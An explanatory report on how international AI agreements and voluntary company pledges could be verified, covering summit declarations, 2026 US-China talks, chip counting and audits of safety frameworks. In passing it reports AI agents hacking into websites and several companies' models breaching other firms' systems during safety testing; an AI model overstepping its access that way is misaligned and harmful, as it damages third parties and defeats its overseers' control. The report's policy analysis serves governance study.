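# Verifying international AI agreements: declarations, chip tracking and export controls

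## What governments have agreed on AI and what verifying it means

Governments have reached international agreements and understandings on how they will develop, use or restrict artificial intelligence (AI). These have multiplied since November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. Governments issued further declarations at summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened a treaty for signature in September 2024. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

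None of these agreements allows one government to inspect another's data centers, count its chips or demand records of what its computers ran. Most are non-binding declarations, which state intentions but create no legal duty, and the treaty relies on its parties to report on themselves. If a signatory broke a commitment, the others would usually have no agreed procedure for finding out. Several are worded so loosely that nobody could say what would count as a violation.

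### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose two governments agree that neither will allow a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP on its territory without telling the other 30 days ahead. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, so the threshold is a total amount of arithmetic.

Monitoring means gathering information about what the other party does. An analyst might have satellite pictures of a new building with its own electrical substation, customs records for 30,000 chips, and a company's announcement of a new model. Governments monitor each other's AI industries even without an agreement.

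Verification means using that information to judge whether the other party is keeping the rule. Here the analyst has to get from "this building drew full power for three months" to "these chips carried out one training run of more than 10^26 FLOP, and no notice came". That is a much harder step, because a building full of chips answering users' questions can look the same from above as one training a model. The analyst may conclude that the rule was kept or broken, but an honest analyst will sometimes have to say that it is impossible to tell.

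Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks the rule or physically stopping the breach. The injured government might cut off chip sales or suspend its own commitments under the agreement. It can act on bad evidence or do nothing despite excellent evidence.

Governments can do any one of these jobs without the others. The United States puts China at a disadvantage by restricting which AI chips may go there, even though there is no agreement for China to break. Intelligence agencies can collect a great deal about a rival's laboratories without having a rule to compare it with. Verification is the only one of the three that depends on how the promise is worded. The rule above specifies a quantity, a place, a deadline and who must give notice. If the two governments had promised only to "cooperate on frontier AI risks", no satellite picture could show that one of them had failed to do so.

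### The main agreements

The table lists the texts and understandings that come up most often. The US-China entries show what each government announced, because neither has published a jointly signed AI text.

| Agreement | Who signed | Binding in law? | What the signatories promised | Reporting, inspection or penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | To identify shared safety risks and build national policies around them | None |
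| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers); China signed neither | No | To cooperate on safety testing and work toward thresholds for severe risk | None for governments |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and bodies, including China; not the US or UK | No | To make AI inclusive, open, safe and sustainable | None |
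| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No | To widen access to AI and share tools and practices voluntarily | None |
| Council of Europe convention, opened September 2024 | The EU, UK, US, Canada and Japan among others; not China | Yes, for parties that ratify, once it is in force | To keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Self-reports to other parties; no international inspection or penalties |
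| US-China summit, Washington, September 2026 | No joint AI text; matching statements from each government | No published legal duty | To set up an incident channel and hold a dialogue | None published |
| US-China meeting, Shenzhen, November 2026 | No joint AI text; separate and differing accounts | No published legal duty | US account: guardrails, and humans in military decisions. Chinese account: coordination on risk, and human control of AI | None published |

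The number of signatories is a poor guide to an agreement's strength. The United States and China both joined the New Delhi declaration, but its commitments were voluntary and required neither to give anything up. At the Seoul summit, sixteen AI developers made a promise that was easier to check. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit and to state in them the point at which a risk would become intolerable. Outsiders could check whether the documents appeared on time, regardless of how well the companies kept their promise. The governments' own Seoul texts contained no equivalent commitment.

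The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty in the table. It enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Signing without ratifying does not make a state a party. Each party must have a domestic oversight body and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they negotiate.

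For verifying limits on advanced AI, however, the convention's exemptions matter more than its reporting duty. It does not cover national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because large training runs happen before release, the only legally binding agreement described here mostly excludes the activity that a rule like the 10^26 FLOP example would cover.

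### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the US and China would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of the talks and that China had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

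The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes the White House fact sheet on Trump's Washington summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, which says the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and set up a dialogue whose next exchange would take place by November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives the Chinese foreign ministry's wording, which is almost the same but uses "AI". Each government issued its own statement, and the two agree on substance. A verifier can therefore treat the channel and the dialogue as things both governments say they accepted, which is not true of most of what followed in November.

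As of mid-November, the U.S.-China emergency mechanism was not yet operational, and the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026), citing Reuters. China's account of the November meeting, as summarized in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on.

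Opening the line would also leave most of its design undecided. Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements on who would staff the line or what would follow an alert. The governments also haven't published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP asked about the plan for the Straits Times piece, wondered whether it would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

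The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times also quoted, nevertheless called a hotline a step in the right direction. He worried about an episode like the recent ones in which OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked into websites, but with sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure as the target. He said it was unclear how either government would then assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline would let Washington quickly tell Beijing that an incident was an accident, but Beijing could not use it to check that claim. Its value in a crisis would therefore depend on trust or on evidence from elsewhere.

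The sender may not know much either. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, though some states have passed such laws, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the superpowers will tame artificial intelligence"), a commentary published in the Slovenian newspaper Delo before the November talks. The voluntary accord between the White House and leading technology firms sets no reporting deadlines and does not require firms to notify regulators. The main US testing center for AI, CAISSI, has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

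The commentary adds that China has far more power over its companies but splits oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical capacity. Many of the best experts work in private research institutes that have no authority to demand access to a company's most advanced models. Either government could therefore miss a warning that it would otherwise pass on.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), Trump told NBC that the two leaders favored at least minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. Back in Washington the next day, he called them "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would look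 like, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. There is nothing to verify yet, because this is one leader's description of an intention.

The understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions made by AI also rests on an American account. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on it, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him. In a single sentence, he said both that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". An air-defense system that fires by itself at an incoming missile would breach the first rule, which is broader, but might be acceptable under the second.

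VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"), compared Bessent's version with that of the Chinese foreign ministry, which wrote of preventing AI safety risks and keeping the technology under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The US administration has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, a question the Centrum.cz article also raises. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans. Bessent's version extends to military operations generally.

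TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, published in late November, found no public explanation from either government of how anyone would monitor compliance. An easy method is hard to imagine, because checking whether a person approved a strike would mean examining software and procedures inside a military headquarters, where either country is very unlikely to admit a foreign inspector.

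The leaders did release one joint text in Shenzhen, a "peace declaration" with Russian President Vladimir Putin. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists its subjects as United Nations reform, fuel supply, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Nearly all the agreements in the table above also don't force anyone to comply.

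At the APEC meeting, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. Xi called on China and the United States to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July, he had asked for shared governance rules and technical standards.

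Trump objects to global rules, but he presented the guardrails as a deal between "the two of us". Xi has not mentioned inspections in his public appeals. In September, Trump told reporters he did not want to share access with a country that the United States was ahead of. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. That remark should concern a verifier most, because on-site inspection would require sharing access. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The presidents' next chance to add detail is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

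### Why researchers count chips

If governments wanted a rule they could check, they would need something to measure. The usual candidate is compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. AI chips provide this power. They are processors built for AI calculations, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American firm Nvidia sells to data centers.

The size of a training run follows from the size of the model. A language model has parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are fragments of text. For each token the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. This gives a standard approximation:

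training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.)

Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts use as a common unit, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual for training, though large runs get perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost close to $900 million. They would draw about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking, so an operation of that size is hard to hide in an office building.

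The same arithmetic also gives an upper limit on what a site can have computed, which is the number of chips multiplied by their maximum speed and the time available. A data center with 1,000 H100s could do at most about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, and that assumes full efficiency, which no real site reaches. An inspector who trusted the chip count could rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP there that year without seeing any code. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because companies and governments are least willing to show their code and data.

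*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general argument for governing AI through computing power. AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and a finished model fits on a few storage drives. Chips, however, take up space, use electricity and can be in only one place at a time. Suppliers can also refuse to sell them, and only a handful of firms are capable of carrying out several of the stages in their supply chain.

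| Stage | Main firms |
| --- | --- |
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD; Google and Amazon for their own data centers; Huawei in China |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML of the Netherlands, the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines behind the most advanced chips |
| Other manufacturing equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the US; Tokyo Electron in Japan |
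| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, well ahead of Samsung and Intel; SMIC in China |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron in the US |
| Packaging of processor and memory into one unit | TSMC and ASE in Taiwan; Amkor in the US |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron in Taiwan; Dell and Supermicro in the US |

A count of chips could start at any of these stages, but fabrication and packaging look best because almost every leading AI chip outside China passes through TSMC. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which includes a pledge to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA's list of signatories includes Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose cooperation a count would also need.

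The concentration may also be temporary. "China makes chips too," Trump said on his return from Shenzhen, according to KJZZ, and if American firms do not sell to China, Chinese firms will make their own. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips that US licenses allow, which he attributed to its effort to build its own supply. He also judged China "probably many years behind", though he had reason to say so because he was defending US policy at the time. But even if China's industry lags, a count based on TSMC's and Nvidia's records would miss Chinese-made chips in the country that American verifiers would most want to examine.

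Knowing a chip's location is not enough to identify who is using it. Companies rent computing power across borders, so a chip in one country may be training a model for a developer in another. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a compute limit that covers the most capable models one year may miss equally capable ones a few years later.

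## Checking whether a non-binding AI pledge was kept

A government, journalist or student can audit a pledge without inspection rights, because the audit needs only the pledge's text and public evidence. It takes five steps.

1. Split the text into single promises. "We will test our models and share the results" contains two, and a company may keep one and break the other.
2. For each promise, note who must act, what they must do, by what date, and what an outsider would see if they did it.
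3. Decide what will count as a pass. Then search the places where the actor would normally publish such evidence, and save dated copies, because organizations revise and delete web pages.
4. Score each promise.
5. Where the search turned up nothing, decide whether the actor did nothing or merely published nothing.

If a company promised to publish a document and nobody can find it, the company has broken its promise, and an auditor should record the pledge as "not done". If the company promised to protect its models from theft but has published nothing about its security, the auditor has learned very little. The security may be excellent, and the company may have good reason to keep the details private. The auditor should record this as "not disclosed" and count it separately, because a combined total would not show how many promises were broken.

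### Two clauses from the Seoul commitments

The companies' promise at Seoul to publish safety frameworks is part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The frameworks were due at the Paris summit, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates to 10 and 11 February 2025. The commitments also include a promise that outsiders can't check. In a passage quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), signatories undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they set themselves.

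| | Publish a safety framework | Abandon a model whose risks stay above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must act | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| Action | Put a document with risk thresholds on public view | Stop developing the model, or never release it |
| Date | The Paris summit, February 2025 | None; it depends on the company's own test results |
| What an outsider would see | The document | Usually nothing, because an abandoned model looks like one that never existed |
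| What would prove a breach | No document by the deadline | Internal results above the threshold, and a decision to go ahead anyway |
| Likely score | Kept or not kept | Cannot tell |

The clause about abandoning a model specifies who must act and what they must do, but it is hard to audit because the company decides whether the condition has been met, using its own tests. When the company releases a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found the risks acceptable or broke its pledge. It would help if companies also promised to publish the test results and the threshold together with each release. Outsiders could then at least catch a company whose own figures contradicted its decision.

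### The 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) audited whether sixteen companies had kept eight commitments made to the Biden administration. Most of the companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple did so in July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each of which quoted the original text. For example, a commitment on research into societal risks became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

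Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and yes-or-no question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team then settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

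The companies did worst on securing model weights, the parameters of a trained model. A thief who copies the weights has the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The average is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 percent in its results section, but only the lower figure fits the company scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three criteria, which leaves at most one each for Google and Amazon. The total is therefore at most 8 of a possible 48 points, or about 17 percent.

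Companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34 percent, with eight companies at zero). Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so it covers both "not done" and "not disclosed". The 17 percent therefore does not establish that AI companies guard their models badly. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The researchers acknowledge that companies have reason to say little about security. But for each of the three security criteria, they found at least one company that met it based on public documents, so they argue that the others could probably disclose more.

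High scores can also be misleading. The highest score, 92 percent, was for watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images, but many companies earned those points only because they make no audio or image models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent. An auditor would do better to mark such cases "not applicable" for companies without these models.

The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

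### Who published a framework after Seoul

Checking whether companies kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework doesn't require a 30-question rubric. Sixteen companies originally made the promise, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the 20 had still published no framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. That leaves twelve companies, the same as the number of frameworks that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found the following month in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

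It is harder to reconstruct how many companies met the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI certainly did, since they had published their frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul pledge existed. The reference list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates Naver's framework to 2024 and those of Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 to 2025. For the 2025 frameworks, the year alone does not show whether they met the February deadline. Cohere's file name includes the month, but the document could still have appeared before or after the summit. xAI published a document in time but labeled it a draft, so the auditor has to decide whether a draft counts. Scoring this pledge therefore takes some judgment and a set of archived web pages, even though it had a clear date and a visible result.

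The companies had also made promises about what the frameworks would contain. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The benchmark is demanding, and some of the scorers helped devise it. But much higher scores were possible, since a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

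Thresholds matter most for the Seoul pledge because signatories had promised to say when a risk would become intolerable. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with "may consider" or "as appropriate". An auditor can confirm that the documents exist and contain passages about thresholds, but will rarely be able to tell whether a company has crossed one.

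A company that expects fines for breaking its own promises also has a reason to word them vaguely. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, has run a reporting framework for the code since February 2025. Participation is voluntary for companies and other organizations that develop advanced AI, and governments do not report on themselves.

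Participants fill in a common questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and what they publish about their models. It also covers labeling AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers online. About 20 organizations took part in the first round, in April 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large Japanese firms.

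The OECD does not audit or grade the answers. If a company writes that it tests every model before release, that is useful to know, but nobody visits to check, and two companies can give the same answer about very different tests. The framework's advantage over the White House commitments is that companies answer the same questions in the same place. An auditor can quickly see who has filed a report and which questions they avoided, and can compare answers from year to year, without having to search through company blogs.

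### How a promise can change while a company keeps it

Companies can also change what a policy requires while keeping their promise to have one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable.

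Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also sets itself public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

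Anthropic's firm promises to delay a model are now in an appendix, and they depend on what competitors do. They cover models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risks, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. It has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. Outsiders can hardly check these conditions because they depend on what Anthropic believes about other companies' unreleased work.

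In an announcement explaining its reasons, Anthropic (2026) said the capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

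Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". The company had hoped governments would act as capabilities grew, but they had moved slowly. In the policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It says it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

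These reasons are serious, but any party to a voluntary agreement could give them once keeping it became burdensome, so a verifier should expect to hear them again.

An auditor who asked only whether Anthropic had a published framework would have answered yes both before and after the revision. But the Seoul clause on abandoning a model, as quoted, makes no exception for what competitors do, so version 3.0 appears to promise less than Anthropic agreed to in 2024.

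Some of the new promises are easier to audit than the old one. Anthropic says it will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and hire a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. That review will not judge whether the models are safe. A risk report needs review by outside experts only if it covers one of the very capable models and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic chooses the experts, subject to rules on conflicts of interest.

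In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still relied largely on self-reporting. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Stelling and colleagues had already found that some revised frameworks seemed to weaken commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic at least published its reasons and a log of changes. It has kept revising its policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. An auditor therefore has to test a company's conduct against the version in force at the time.

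### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, each company is to have four layers: controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees everything. The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

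The pact introduces the four layers with the words "we believe each company should implement". A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose security conditions on foreign investments, objects to that wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The negotiator says any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement because nobody could prove a statement that uses them false. According to the article, the pact uses "will" only where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards.

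That criticism is a little too strong, because the companies did commit themselves. The Accord includes the sentence "each of our companies are committed to doing this", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the Accord doesn't define the arrangements they committed to or give dates for them.

The outside auditor is the clearest example. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord leaves open who may do the auditing, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. The same firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then assess them. One company could honor the commitment with a thorough audit and another with a narrow one that left out the main risks. Desai is right that these rules are missing, though her firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain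 from stricter ones.

The White House added some dates on 3 December, after officials met the companies. The table compares the Accord with those dates, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The last column gives example wording that an auditor could test.

| Subject | Accord, September 2026 | White House statement, December 2026 | Wording an auditor could test |
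| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside auditor | Companies should work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | By 31 December 2026, each company will publish the auditor's name, the scope of the audit and any other business between them |
| Internal controls | Companies should have "robust" controls | Minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | By 31 January 2027, each company will publish its standards, and its auditor will report publicly on whether it meets them |
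| Board committee | Companies should designate an independent committee | Companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 | The committee will meet by 31 January 2027, and the company will publish its members and the date |
| Shared standards | Companies "will meet regularly" | No date reported | Companies will meet every three months and publish what they decide |

The December dates are an improvement because they make it possible to check whether a company has an auditor by 31 December. But the reported terms do not require the company to name the auditor or publish the findings, so outsiders may again have to record the result as "not disclosed". A company whose board committee never met could also still say that it had aimed to hold a meeting.

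Outside auditors cannot split a pledge into individual promises to check if its text is secret. For example, an executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews advanced models, but the White House kept the framework private. In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported critics' fears that officials might be quietly deciding who got a head start. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

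### What outsiders can learn, and whether disclosure helps

Outsiders are good at establishing public acts, such as who signed, attended, published a document or filed a report. For instance, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and AMD's Lisa Su among those who attended the White House meeting and did not sign.

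Outsiders mostly cannot see what happens inside an AI laboratory, including whether a company ran its safety tests properly or whether managers overruled the people who ran them. Government conduct is even harder to check because governments can classify the evidence. For example, the public can confirm that a state passed an AI law after the Bletchley summit, but not which AI models its defense ministry is training.

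A developer's conduct sometimes leaves evidence outside the company. The Accord's signatories say their models should not hack into other systems in unintended ways. If a model does, the victim may find evidence on its own computers even if the developer stays silent. Nolan reported in August that Meta had become the third major AI company, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

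Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that publication changes behavior even when nobody can check every claim. Once a company announces a standard, its staff have a target, its rivals have something to match, and critics can embarrass it for falling short. Anthropic says its scaling policy had this effect, because the need to comply pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that the ideas then influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

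That is a company's account of its own success. The safeguards, the rival frameworks and the laws all exist, but showing that the policy caused them is much harder. Anthropic might have built the filters anyway as its models improved.

The White House scores raise the same difficulty. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing may have changed little.

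Evidence from outside AI suggests that disclosure helps critics. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kogen of an index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen used internal documents and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners information they could use. This finding does not show how much the companies changed.

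Better evidence would be easy to collect. Wang and colleagues recommend measures such as having each company publish a report, six months after making a commitment, on what it did to meet each promise and whether it would have done the same without signing.

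## Learning from earlier voluntary technology agreements

Governments that want to restrain a technology can sign a treaty or make an informal agreement, such as a joint statement or two matching speeches. Nearly all AI agreements so far are informal. Governments and scientists have used informal agreements to restrain nuclear tests, missile exports, genetic engineering and hacking. Under one set of promises, governments removed thousands of nuclear weapons from ships and army units. Another agreement, to stop nuclear tests, ended when one party announced that it would resume them.

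### Why governments choose informal agreements

A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but can issue a joint statement immediately. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, adds that informal agreements let leaders bargain quietly, avoid a visible national pledge and change or abandon the terms later. He thinks they can be used for major matters too, since the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis with one. Part of that deal, the removal of American missiles from Turkey, stayed secret for years.

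Informal agreements also suit fast-changing technology because the parties can revise the terms as they learn more. Such agreements intrude less on sovereignty, and governments that disagree about the details can still sign them.

The disadvantage of a voluntary agreement is that other governments have less reason to believe the promise. Guzman, a legal scholar, finds it puzzling that states so often leave out monitoring and dispute procedures, since both would make their promises more credible. He argues that they do so because penalties between states usually hurt everyone. A court can order a company that breaks a contract to compensate the other side, but a state that breaks an agreement loses some of its reputation without compensating its partner.

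Suppose a treaty with strong penalties would cut the chance of a violation from 40 to 30 percent but double the joint damage from the penalties, from 10 units to 20. The expected damage from penalties rises by 2 units, from 4 (0.4 × 10) to 6 (0.3 × 20). Since the treaty prevents a violation one time in ten, it is worth having only if preventing a violation is worth more than 20 units. By this reasoning, governments that expect a breach of an AI agreement to be catastrophic should want a treaty with strong penalties. If they keep choosing weak agreements, they may doubt the danger or doubt that penalties would deter anyone.

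Governments also have to decide how precise an agreement should be and who interprets it. Even an informal agreement can be precise. The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty with numerical limits on long-range nuclear weapons, but in 1981 the State Department said the country "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets showed the same restraint. Both sides largely kept to the limits until President Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Because the text was precise, Reagan could name the missile and the rule it broke when he accused the Soviets of cheating in 1985.

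President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement in 1972. Lipson describes it as vague and says it wrongly suggested that the United States accepted the Soviet position on competition in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement". Trump and Xi's "minimum guardrails" could become a pseudoagreement too if each government later insists on its own interpretation.

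### Nuclear restraint without inspectors

On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest series of nuclear tests yet, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked others to do the same. This put the United States under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. President Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to hold a conference of scientists on how to monitor a ban. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a system for detecting tests was feasible. Eisenhower then promised to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began.

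By early November all three countries had stopped testing, without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union feared that foreign inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its stock of deliverable nuclear weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Each side relied on its own seismometers and air samples, which were good at detecting large explosions in the atmosphere but could miss small ones underground.

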